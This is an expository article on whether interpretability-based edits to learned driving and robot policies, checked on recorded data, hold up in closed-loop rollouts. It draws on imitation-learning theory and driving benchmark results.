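# Do interpretability fixes validated offline survive closed-loop deployment of learned policies?

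## What is an interpretability fix, and what does checking it offline mean?

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to its next action. In today's driving systems, robots and language-model agents, the policy is usually a large neural network. Training sets the network's weights, rather than a programmer writing its rules, so engineers have to work out afterwards what it computes. Mechanistic interpretability attempts this by studying the network's internal representations, and it has also produced ways to alter them. For example, a researcher who thinks that one internal feature makes a car brake for shadows can switch that feature off and leave the rest of the network alone. An edit is a deliberate change of this kind to a policy's activations or weights, guided by an interpretation of them, and a fix is an edit that someone claims will improve behaviour.

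Interpretability fixes are attractive because many need no retraining, but checking them is harder. The easiest way is to run the edited policy on recorded data. This doesn't show how the policy's actions would change what it observes next, because the recording is fixed.

### A car that learns to keep its lane

A network built at the chip maker NVIDIA is a good running example because it only steers. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the network takes a single image from a front-facing camera and outputs a steering command, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Using 1/r makes the command for driving straight zero instead of infinity. The team recorded video and steering while people drove for about 72 hours, kept the footage in which the driver stayed in lane, and trained the network to reduce the squared difference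 between its command and the driver's. Training a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions is called imitation learning.

The recorded frames are logged states, which are situations that arose while someone else was steering. If the network steers instead and turns slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from a little further left, and the network's next command responds to that image. Situations that a policy reaches through its own actions are called on-policy states, and one episode of acting and observing the results is called a rollout.

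Logged and on-policy states can differ a lot. If the human always drove near the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no examples of recovery from the edge. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) calls this mismatch distribution shift. The NVIDIA team writes that with human data alone, the car slowly drifts off the road. This is an example of compounding error, in which small mistakes lead to unfamiliar views and so to further mistakes. To prevent this drift, the team added artificially shifted and rotated images to the training set, each paired with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

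There are two ways to evaluate such a network:

- Offline, or open-loop, evaluation feeds it recorded frames and scores its outputs. No output ever moves the car.
- Closed-loop evaluation carries the outputs out, in simulation or on a road, and scores what happens.

A closed loop can be simple, as in the simulator that Bojarski and colleagues built. It sends the network the first frame of a recorded drive, applies the returned command to a model of the vehicle, and warps the next frame to show the view from the simulated car's new position. It then sends the network that frame and repeats the process. When the car strays more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts a human intervention and puts the car back. The score counts each intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90% autonomy.

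### The edits

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, written h below. Later layers compute the action from h. The edits in this family replace h with h′, and the later layers then run as usual.

Ablation removes something. The researcher sets a component's activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs. A finer version removes only one direction w from the activations:

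h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If a component of the lane-keeping network responds to tar seams and pulls the car towards them, the obvious first fix to try is ablating it.

Activation patching swaps something in from another run. It needs a pair of inputs, say a clean picture of a road and the same picture with a misleading seam. The researcher copies some component's activations from one run into the other and measures the change in a score M, such as steering error:

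effect = M(original run) − M(run with the activations swapped)

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) shows which are necessary for it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two components both carry the lane position and either is enough, restoring one of them restores the behaviour, but corrupting one does not change it.

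*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting an input push a model outside its normal range, and suggests that the resulting interpretations may be unreliable. Patching from a paired run is mostly a diagnostic tool. A car on the road has no clean version of the current image to patch from, so a deployable fix usually takes one of the other forms.

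Steering, which here has nothing to do with the wheel, adds a direction v to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the mean activation over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the mean over examples of the unwanted behaviour. For the car, the wanted examples might be frames in which the driver was correcting back towards the centre, and the unwanted examples frames in which the driver was not.

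Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small extra network trained to rewrite activations as a long list of features, z, of which only a few are active at once. An encoder E computes z = E(h), a decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h, and training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a bad copy. The second penalises total feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. Some variants instead keep only the k largest features. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most and give it a name, such as "stop sign".

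To edit a feature, one changes its entry in z and decodes. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, use

zᵢ′ = max(0, zᵢ + αsᵢ)

where sᵢ puts features on a common scale and the maximum stops a feature from going negative. A positive α amplifies the feature; a sufficiently negative one ablates it. Their planner generates a set of candidate trajectories and picks the one with the lowest predicted error, so an edit can alter the candidates, the choice among them, or both. There is a catch in the decoding step. D(z) is only an approximation of h, so passing activations through the SAE changes them even before anyone touches a feature, unless the researcher adds the missing remainder back.

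Edits can also change the weights, which makes them persist. ROME, for example, locates the layer that stores a language model's faulty association, then adds a small correction to that layer's weight matrix.

### Reading a variable versus changing it

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are learned, and g converts the result into the required form. For example, one could train a probe on the lane-keeping network's activations to predict the car's distance from the lane centre. If it predicts that distance well on new frames, the activations contain information about it.

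A probe can read a property accurately from a network that doesn't use that property to steer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes several ways an accurate probe can mislead. Later layers may never use the property. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with it, as the amount of grass in view correlates with distance from the centre. A flexible enough probe may also fit noise. A partial safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does.

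Testing whether the network uses a variable requires changing the variable and observing the output. One method erases the probe's direction from the activations, using the one-direction ablation formula above, and measures the change in behaviour. Worse steering is evidence that the network relied on the direction, though an imprecise erasure can also damage other information. If behaviour doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the variable elsewhere.

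Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) applied a version of both steps to the lane-keeping network in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*. For the reading step, they used the network's internal activations to mark the image regions that seemed to matter most. They then divided recorded images into those regions and everything else, shifted one part sideways while holding the other still, and recorded the steering output. If the marked regions really control steering, shifting them should change the command almost as much as shifting the whole image. This is a proper causal test, but it changes the input rather than the network's internals. It also used only single recorded frames, and the changed commands never moved a car.

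### Four grades of evidence

Papers on interpretability fixes report very different kinds of success, which are easy to confuse. Research on world models, which predict how an environment will evolve, has the same problem. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey this research and describe a recurring "claim/evidence mismatch", in which papers claim more about a model's usefulness than their tests can establish. They propose ranking evidence on eight levels, from plausible-looking video up to usefulness for improving a policy. Four levels are enough for interpretability fixes.

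| Grade | Where the inputs come from | What gets scored | What the edited policy receives back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconstruction | Logged states | Fit between the interpretation and the activations | Nothing |
| 2. Logged actions | Logged states | The edited policy's outputs, one situation at a time | Nothing |
| 3. Non-reactive simulation | One logged state per test | A short plan, played out among other agents that do not react | Nothing after the first input |
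| 4. Full rollouts | The edited policy's own behaviour | What happens over the episode | New observations at every step |

Grade 1 covers probe accuracy and the usual SAE quality measures, before any edit has been tried. Unexplained variance is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the variance of the activations. Loss recovery measures how much performance survives when the reconstruction is substituted into the network, on a scale where 0 is as bad as ablating the activations and 1 is as good as leaving them alone. An SAE can score well on both while the interpretation is wrong about the mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that reconstructing activations is different from reconstructing the computation, because an SAE may produce the same values in a different way. Both measures are also averages, so a feature that matters in one frame out of ten thousand, when a child steps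 into the road, barely affects them.

At grade 2, the researcher applies the edit and examines the resulting actions on logged states. For imitation-trained drivers, the standard score is the mean absolute or squared difference from the human's command. This score is flawed even apart from feedback, because several actions may be equally safe but only the one the human took gets a perfect score. Other studies test for a predicted change instead. Gagvani and colleagues amplify a feature, rerun the planner, and measure sideways displacement, curvature and braking. They write that their evaluation is entirely open-loop and so does not measure how interventions behave under feedback. Grade 2 checks do not include the frame that would follow the edited action. An edit that stops the car swerving at tar seams might also weaken its response to the lane edge, and logs of competent driving would contain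 hardly any frames where that shows.

Grade 3 runs a plan for a short time. In the driving benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024), for example, the policy receives one real sensor snapshot and commits to a four-second plan, which the simulator scores for collisions, progress and comfort. This improves on grade 2 because a safe plan that differs from the human's no longer counts as an error. But the policy can't revise its plan after the first moment, so it has no chance to correct its mistakes or make them worse. Other drivers also don't react to the car, for example by braking when it cuts in.

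Those are two separate omissions, and "non-reactive" can refer to either. In the nuPlan simulator, which supplies many driving benchmarks, the car can replan continually as it moves while surrounding traffic replays its recorded paths. The simulator also has a mode in which the other vehicles respond to the car. *DriveZero* (2026) reports 15-second closed-loop tests in both modes. A run with replayed traffic meets the definition of a rollout, since the car's actions determine its later observations, but it falls short of grade 4 wherever other agents' responses matter. The difference is negligible for lane-keeping on an empty road but could largely determine the result for a fix to merging behaviour. The NVIDIA simulator also falls in between, because its camera view follows the simulated car while the other cars in the video repeat their recorded movements.

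Grade 4 evidence comes from full rollouts, which measure performance directly through success rate (the share of rollouts in which the policy completes the task), collisions, or distance between human interventions. But a simulator only imitates real images and drivers. For example, nuPlan's reactive vehicles follow a simple car-following model along lane centres. Rare accidents show up in the statistics only after an enormous amount of driving. A better success rate also doesn't confirm the explanation behind the fix. An edit can help for reasons its designer never thought of, so grade 1 evidence is still useful when a grade 4 result is available.

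### When does an offline gain carry over?

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) provides notation for stating the question precisely. Every action in every situation has a cost between 0 and 1. A policy π, run for T steps, visits a distribution of situations that depends on π, and its total cost J(π) is T times its average cost over that distribution.

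Write A(p, q) for the average cost of the actions that policy q would choose in the situations that policy p reaches. Then J(π) = T · A(π, π). If π′ is the edited policy, the effect of the edit in rollouts is

J(π′) − J(π) = T · [A(π, π′) − A(π, π)] + T · [A(π′, π′) − A(π, π′)]

The first bracket compares the two policies' actions in situations that the original policy reaches. The second measures the effect of ending up in different situations because of the edit. A grade 2 test on human driving estimates A(expert, π′) − A(expert, π), which is not exactly either bracket, and it usually replaces the true cost with a proxy such as distance from the human's command. Recording the original policy's rollouts and testing the edit on them would estimate the first bracket. The second can't be estimated until the edited policy acts or someone finds a reliable way to predict which situations it would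 reach.

The offline–closed-loop gap is the difference between an edit's effect on logged states and its effect in rollouts. The gap would be small for an edit that changed only when the car switches on its headlights, because the car's path would hardly change and the second bracket would be close to zero. It could be large for an edit that makes every steering command a little gentler, if the cost counts discomfort as well as leaving the road. The edited action could have a lower cost in every situation considered separately, yet the car could correct too weakly and spend more and more of its time near the verge. For any fix, we therefore need to know when an improvement at grades 1 to 3 implies one at grade 4.

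## Why do small errors on logged data grow when the policy acts?

The relevant theory comes from imitation learning, where researchers asked how badly a policy can perform in use if it almost always matches the expert on the expert's own recordings. Most of this theory also applies to an edited policy if we treat the unedited policy as the expert.

### One wrong command in ten thousand

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that the expert and the policy are both deterministic, and that in the situations the expert reaches, the policy chooses a different action with probability ε at each step. If both run from the same start with the same chance events, they pass through the same situations until the policy first departs from the expert, so the offline error rate applies up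 to and including that step. The chance that the first departure comes at step t is therefore at most ε.

After that departure, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and the recordings contain no information about its behaviour there. In the worst case it pays the maximum cost of 1 at that step and at each of the T − t steps that remain. Adding up the possible departure times gives

J(π) − J(expert) ≤ ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

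which is of order εT².

Suppose a lane-keeping network issues ten commands a second for a minute (T = 600) and differs from the human driver in one frame out of ten thousand. If each wrong command added a cost of 1 and had no further effect, the expected extra cost would be 0.06, but the bound allows up to 18.

Errors do grow this much in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own previous output as input. The formula they give matches a simple case in which each item is a 0 or a 1, and a mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake flips it back. If the error rate is 1% when the previous item is correct, the formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 items, rather than the one that the error rate alone would suggest.

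### DAgger: collecting data where the policy goes

The quadratic term comes from having no data after the first departure. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues introduced to collect that data:

1. The expert acts for some episodes, and the researcher trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The current policy acts, and the researcher records the situations it reaches. In early rounds the expert can take over for a random share of the steps, because a poor policy may otherwise spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach.
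3. The expert states which action it would have taken in each recorded situation. These answers serve only as training labels.
4. The researcher adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the researcher keeps the policy that does best on validation.

The benefit depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let ε now stand for the policy's error rate on its own states instead of the expert's. Suppose the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the episode. Moving the handover one step later changes the outcome only if the policy picks a different action at that step, which happens with average probability ε and costs at most u. Moving it from the start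 of the episode to the end takes T such changes, so

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

DAgger guarantees J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1) if the number of rounds N is roughly proportional to uT. Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T.

The cost is now of order εT, but only under two conditions. First, the expert must be able to recover from the policy's mistakes. A driver who takes over half a metre from the lane centre can return to it within seconds, so u is small however long the drive. On a cliff road, recovery may be impossible after one wrong turn, in which case u is about T and the cost is again quadratic in T. Second, some policy of the chosen type must be able to imitate the expert in all the collected situations. If the expert uses information that the policy lacks, ε_N stays large.

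In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer round a floating track, where the kart could fall off at any point. More laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which collected one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the kart had stopped falling off by round 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck right against one, because it had no examples of that position. Policies trained on situations they had reached themselves eventually learned to get free.

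In the DAgger handwriting experiment, by contrast, the model read words letter by letter, with its previous prediction as an extra input. Training on the correct previous letters gave 83.6% character accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The small gain makes sense because earlier predictions affect only that extra input, while most of the input is the image of the current letter.

DAgger needs an expert who can label unfamiliar situations and a safe place to run bad policies, so plain imitation remains attractive. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) still lists quadratically compounding error as a possible drawback of fully offline methods. Later theory has shown that quadratic growth can sometimes be avoided, but also that error sometimes grows even faster.

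### When plain imitation is safe, and when it is worse than quadratic

The side-by-side argument counts departures step by step, but we can instead count the episodes that contain one. Let δ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert at any point in an expert episode, and let R be the largest total cost an episode can have. The policy matches the expert until it departs, so the expected extra cost is at most δR. If each step can cost 1, then R = T, and since δ is at most Tε, the bound is again εT². If the only cost is 1 for failing the task, then R = 1 and the bound is εT.

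It is also possible for δ not to grow with T. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes theory in which imitation with the log-loss can remove the harmful effect of a longer task. The log-loss penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. Summed over an episode, it measures how well the policy predicts the expert's whole sequence of actions. If one network makes all the decisions, longer episodes also supply more training examples, so its error per step can fall as T rises. This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which holds ε fixed while T grows.

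This correction helps trained imitators more than it helps edits. Ablating a feature doesn't minimise log-loss over whole episodes, so nothing in the procedure keeps δ small. Researchers could still measure δ on recordings of the unedited policy, as the share of episodes in which the edit changes at least one action. If an edit changed one action in a thousand and the changes were independent, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes would contain at least one change.

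Robots and cars pose a further problem because their actions are continuous. If a network commands a steering angle of 2.001 degrees where the human chose 2 degrees, that technically counts as a mistake. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can estimate a smooth function from n exact examples to within about 1/n and still almost never hit the right value exactly. The error rate ε is then 1, which makes the classical bound uninformative. We instead have to measure the size of the error and determine whether the system shrinks or amplifies it.

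Their main result is a family of control problems in which errors grow severely. Each system is stable both without control and under the expert, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially. The policy can reach a small squared error on the expert's states. But for any learning method that returns a smooth policy, either deterministic or with random noise that has the same distribution in every state, the family includes a problem on which the policy's loss when it acts is at least proportional to 1.05^T times that error, up to a cap.

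The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the expert's data. The expert controls both well, but acts differently in each along a direction that the demonstrations barely explore. A policy that stabilises one system in that direction destabilises the other. Taking no action would be safe in both, but it would not match the expert on the recorded states. A small error elsewhere pushes the policy into the unexplored direction, where the deviation multiplies at every step.

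If the system can be unstable without control, the factor by which errors grow rises to 2^T in problems with enough dimensions, and no offline method avoids this, whatever kind of policy it returns. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the learned policy and the system form a stable loop, the policy falls short of the expert by at most a fixed multiple of its error on expert states, however long the episode. Plain imitation also avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the system and the expert's data vary enough in every direction.

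They also simulated one of the hard stable systems. Over a single training run, validation error fell while performance in rollouts got worse. Purely random actions beat every learned policy, since the system settled by itself without systematic interference. Executing several planned actions at a time, without observing the new state in between, avoided exponential error growth for the same reason. These are adversarial constructions, so they don't predict what an ordinary car will do, but they show that stable physics and low validation error together don't guarantee that a policy will perform well when it acts.

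### What replaces the expert when the change is an edit

For a fix, the comparison of interest is between the original policy π and the edited policy π′. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use a quantity called the advantage for such comparisons. Suppose that in state s, π takes some other action a once and then goes back to its usual behaviour for the rest of the episode. Written in terms of costs, the advantage Adv(s, a) is the total future cost that this single change saves. It is negative if the change does harm. (Papers usually write it as A^π(s, a) and count rewards instead.)

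The performance difference lemma expresses the whole effect of the edit through these single changes:

J(π) − J(π′) = Σ E[Adv(sₜ, π′(sₜ))], summed over t = 1, …, T, with sₜ drawn from the states that π′ reaches

The proof again moves the point at which one policy hands over to the other. Suppose π′ acts for the first t − 1 steps and π acts for the rest. If π′ also chooses the action at step t, performance improves by the advantage of that action in the state π′ has reached. Moving the handover from the start to the end, one step at a time, replaces π with π′, so these improvements add up to the difference in performance between the two policies.

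This equation is exact, but it averages over the states that π′ reaches. Even with a perfect estimate of every advantage, a test on recordings would average over the states in the recordings instead.

How wrong can the average be? Suppose the edit changes a deterministic policy's action with probability at most ε per step on π's own states. Run π and π′ side by side. By step t they have had t − 1 chances to diverge, so they are in different states with probability at most ε(t − 1). Let A_max be the largest size of any advantage, positive or negative. Two advantages can differ by at most 2A_max, so using π's states misjudges the saving at step t by at most 2A_max·ε(t − 1). Over the episode, the total error is at most

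2A_max·ε·[0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)] = A_max·ε·T(T − 1)

The saving estimated in the test is at most A_max·ε·T, because the advantage is zero wherever the edit leaves the action unchanged. The possible error is T − 1 times as large. So for any episode longer than two steps, this bound is never enough to prove that an edit helps, however good the result on the old policy's states.

This bound describes the worst case, in which the first changed action always takes the policy to the least favourable states possible. The headlight edit from the previous section could change thousands of actions and stay far below the bound. But the bound does show that a low rate of changed actions isn't enough to rule out large errors without some knowledge of how the system responds.

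Kakade and Langford derived a guarantee for a more cautious change, in which the agent takes the new policy's action with probability α at each step and the old policy's action otherwise. For small α, the benefit grows in proportion to α, while the possible harm from visiting different states grows with α². A new policy with a positive average advantage on the old policy's states is therefore certain to help if α is small enough, though it may do harm if it replaces the old policy entirely. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 1% per step on future rewards and an average advantage of 0.01, their formula gives a safe α of only 1 in 40,000. The guarantee doesn't cover lowering the strength of a steering vector, because the weaker vector still alters every action.

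### A fix that halves the offline error and drives off the road

The bound on ε doesn't help when an edit slightly changes every action, as adding a steering vector or compressing a robot policy's weights usually does. A hypothetical example with one variable shows what matters in that case.

Let x be a car's distance in metres from the lane centre. The road slopes away on both sides, so without correction the distance grows by 10% per step. With a sideways correction u, the next position is

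x′ = 1.1x + u + noise

The expert uses u = −0.6x, which gives x′ = 0.5x + noise. Each step halves any deviation, and the noise gives the expert's positions a standard deviation of 0.05.

The unedited policy uses u = −0.6x + 0.05. It responds correctly to the car's position but constantly pulls to one side, perhaps because of the tar seams in the previous section. Someone finds an internal component that carries the pull and ablates it. The component also carries most of the information about lane position, so the edited policy uses u = −0.05x. The table compares these policies with one produced by another edit, discussed below, that makes the car over-correct. Offline error is the root mean square difference from the expert's command on the expert's states.

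| Policy | Command u | Offline error | Factor applied to x each step | In closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −0.6x | 0 | 0.5 | Stays around 0, typical distance 0.05 |
| Unedited | −0.6x + 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Settles around 0.1 |
| "Fix" | −0.05x | 0.0275 | 1.05 | Runs away |
| Over-correcting edit | −1.8x | 0.06 | −0.7 | Stays around 0, typical distance 0.06 |

The fix cuts the offline error by almost half. The expert stays so close to the centre that the missing part of the correction, 0.55x, is usually only two or three centimetres, less than the pull the edit removed.

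In closed loop the ranking reverses. The unedited car settles on average where x = 0.5x + 0.05, which gives x = 0.1, and stays about 10 centimetres off centre. The edited car multiplies its deviation by 1.05 at each step, or by about 130 over 100 steps, so an initial deviation of 5 centimetres would become 6.6 metres even without noise. Each step also adds new noise, which grows in the same way, so the typical deviation passes one metre after about 40 steps. NVIDIA's simulator counted an intervention at that distance.

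A constant pull shifts where the car settles, but only by a limited amount because the feedback still works. Weakening the feedback changes the multiplier itself. This change barely shows up in data collected near the centre, for much the same reason that the demonstrations in the Simchowitz construction leave a direction unexplored.

Here, recordings of the unedited policy would have given a warning. That policy drives the car further from the centre, around x = 0.1, where the root-mean-square difference from the expert's command is 0.061 for the edited policy and 0.05 for the unedited one. This is partly luck, because the unedited policy's flaw happened to take the car to a position where the edited policy's error is visible. Artificially shifted camera images would be a more dependable check. At half a metre from the centre, the expert's correction is 0.3 metres and the edited policy's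 is 0.025 metres.

Feedback can also correct an edit's mistakes. Suppose an edit leaves the response −0.6x intact but causes an error in one frame that pushes the car 20 centimetres sideways. The deviation halves at each step, falling to 6 millimetres after five. An offline test would count the full error in that frame, but the drive would be almost unaffected.

The over-correcting edit shows that an offline score can also make an edit look worse than it is. This edit removes the pull but makes the response to position three times as strong. Its offline error is 0.06, worse than the unedited policy's 0.05. When the policy drives, the car keeps crossing the centre line, but the swings shrink and its typical distance from the centre is 0.06, compared with 0.11 for the unedited policy. A measure that included passenger comfort might favour the unedited policy because of the weaving. But if the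 aim is to stay in the lane, the edit works, and the offline test would have rejected it.

### Recent evidence from air hockey and driving

If unfamiliar states cause much of the damage, training a policy on the states it reaches itself should repair much of it. Two recent projects report this effect. Both retrained the policy instead of editing its internals, so their results are stronger evidence about what causes the gap between offline and closed-loop performance than about any particular fix.

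In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) trained small "student" policies to copy a larger "teacher" policy that defends a goal in simulated air hockey. The teacher controls a robot arm 50 times a second and keeps defending when the puck disappears from its observations for up to 400 milliseconds. The first student learned only from 20,000 episodes in which the teacher acted. It saved just 67.1% of validation shots even when the puck stayed visible.

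They then applied one round of DAgger. Student policies acted for another 20,000 episodes, and the teacher labelled every step with the action it would have taken. A student with the same architecture and random seed, trained on the combined data, saved 98.7% of the shots.

Adding the student's own states also doubled the number of episodes in the dataset, and the second student trained from scratch on all of it. A control with 20,000 extra teacher-driven episodes would have separated the effect of more data from the effect of different data, but the study doesn't report one. It also reports this before-and-after comparison for only one seed. In a separate run, Fan and Obst found that the 95th-percentile distance from the training data was 16.8 times as large for student histories as for those from teacher-controlled episodes. This finding and the Super Tux Kart result, where more expert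 laps made no difference, make distribution shift a plausible explanation for most of the jump.

The final comparison also shows that ε_N remains large after this correction if the policy has no memory, because the policy can't reproduce actions that depend on where the puck has been. Students with a recurrent memory saved about 98% of shots during a 400-millisecond loss of tracking, close to the teacher's 98.2%. A student without memory saved 44.4% after the same kind of correction.

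The driving evidence is richer because it includes tests of individual components. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that could keep its lane but not turn at intersections. They froze its vision encoder, added inputs for the route and the car's motion, and first trained the policy on recorded human driving. They then ran five rounds of driving the policy through simulated scenes and training a new version on the accumulated data. For most of the states the policy reached, a program with access to the map computed a path back to the proper line.

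The test used 433 scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that renders reconstructed real places from wherever the car is. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres or more from its route. Otherwise the score rises with progress, up to 1. The five closed-loop rounds raised the mean score from 0.766 to 0.908. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. The last three added 0.027 in total, and the final round's effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

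Several comparisons point to recovery examples as the reason:

- When Gao and colleagues left the samples with a computed recovery path out of the final training, the score fell by 0.117, and the failures again resembled those of the policy trained only on human recordings.
- Leaving out logged frames seen from artificially shifted positions cost 0.063, even though all the closed-loop data remained. They suggest that the shifted frames cover the surroundings of every logged position, while rollouts cover only the places that earlier policies happened to reach.
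- Training longer on human recordings gave the best open-loop displacement error among the related variants and added the most at-fault failures.

The first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whose states are in the training data, because the closed-loop rounds also introduced the simulator's rendered images. Removing the recovery samples took out most of the data collected in those rounds, but some rendered rollout data remained, so familiarity with the images is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The team also used the 433 scenes to choose its methods, which may have inflated the final score somewhat.

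The policy improved only on what the teaching program corrected. Scenes that ended with the car off the road or off its route fell from 56 to 16. At-fault front collisions stayed at 15, because the recovery paths changed where the car went but never slowed it down. To avoid hitting vehicles ahead, the car depended on the original model's estimate of the vehicle ahead and a hand-written speed rule outside the network. Disabling that rule, along with two minor ones, raised front collisions to 76. The other vehicles replayed recorded paths, so the test provides little evidence about how this policy would deal with drivers who react to it.

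## How well do offline scores predict driving and robot performance?

The bounds in the previous section describe worst cases. To measure how well offline scores predict performance in practice, researchers have tested the same policies on recordings and in rollouts. Nearly all of these studies compare separately trained policies rather than an edited policy with its original, so they are only indirect evidence about interpretability fixes. But they do show which kinds of offline improvement tend to carry over to rollouts.

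Many of these studies report Spearman's rank correlation (ρ). It is 1 when two scores rank the policies in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. If the offline score is an error, a ρ close to −1 is best, because it means that policies with lower errors tend to perform better.

### Good scores without looking at the road

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared the errors of driving networks on recorded frames with how well they drove in a simulator. The correlation was weak, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently. A better choice of validation data and error measure made the correlation much stronger.

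Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about planners in the nuPlan simulator. The usual offline measures are the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's, and the distance at the end of the plan. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dauner's team found no meaningful correlation between either measure and closed-loop driving performance. The planner that came first in the open-loop part of the 2023 nuPlan challenge did poorly in closed loop.

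A planner can also get a good displacement score without using camera images. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built AD-MLP, a small network that ignores the cameras, and it scored very well on nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) matched the best published scores with a network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration (its ego status). This works because about 75% of nuScenes scenarios involve simple straight driving (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), where the current speed is nearly enough to predict where the human driver will be in a few seconds.

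A test like this could easily miss the harm an edit does. If a planner's score depends mostly on ego status, a researcher could ablate all of its information about pedestrians and see almost no change in the score.

Guo and colleagues also list results for AD-MLP on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. AD-MLP completed none of them successfully. It also had the worst displacement error in the comparison on Bench2Drive's own recordings, at 3.64 metres against 1.96 for the next worst. Harder recordings were enough to reveal this planner's weakness without any rollouts, so part of the problem with nuScenes was the choice of recordings.

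Better recordings can't fix every problem with offline scores, though. The same comparison includes TCP, a planner that predicts both a trajectory and direct control commands. TCP succeeded on 30% of routes when it drove from its trajectory alone, but on only 15% when it combined the trajectory with the direct commands. The displacement error is 1.70 metres in both cases because it measures only the trajectory, not how the car uses it.

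### PDMS, EPDMS and Driving Score

NAVSIM, the example of grade 3 evidence in the first section, tries to avoid these problems by simulating each plan. It scores the result with the PDM Score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area.
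- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car is ever less than a second from a collision at its current speed and heading.
- C (comfort) is 0 if acceleration, jerk or turning exceeds fixed limits.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner estimates would be safe.

The benchmark then averages the scores over scenes. Colliding or leaving the road sets a scene's score to zero, while driving slowly lowers it only slightly. A plan with 80% progress and no other fault scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or about 0.92.

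NAVSIM's second version uses an extended score:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC and TLC check driving direction and traffic lights, LK measures lane keeping, and HC and EC measure comfort. EPDMS does not penalize a violation that the human driver also committed. The second version also adds synthetic follow-up images, a form of pseudo-simulation covered in a later section. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics.

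Bench2Drive provides grade 4 evidence. The planner drives whole routes in CARLA among vehicles that react to it, and its Driving Score over n routes is

DS = (1/n) Σᵢ RCᵢ · Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

RCᵢ is the percentage of route i that the car completes, and each infraction j multiplies the route's score by a penalty pᵢⱼ. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, which counts only routes completed without infractions.

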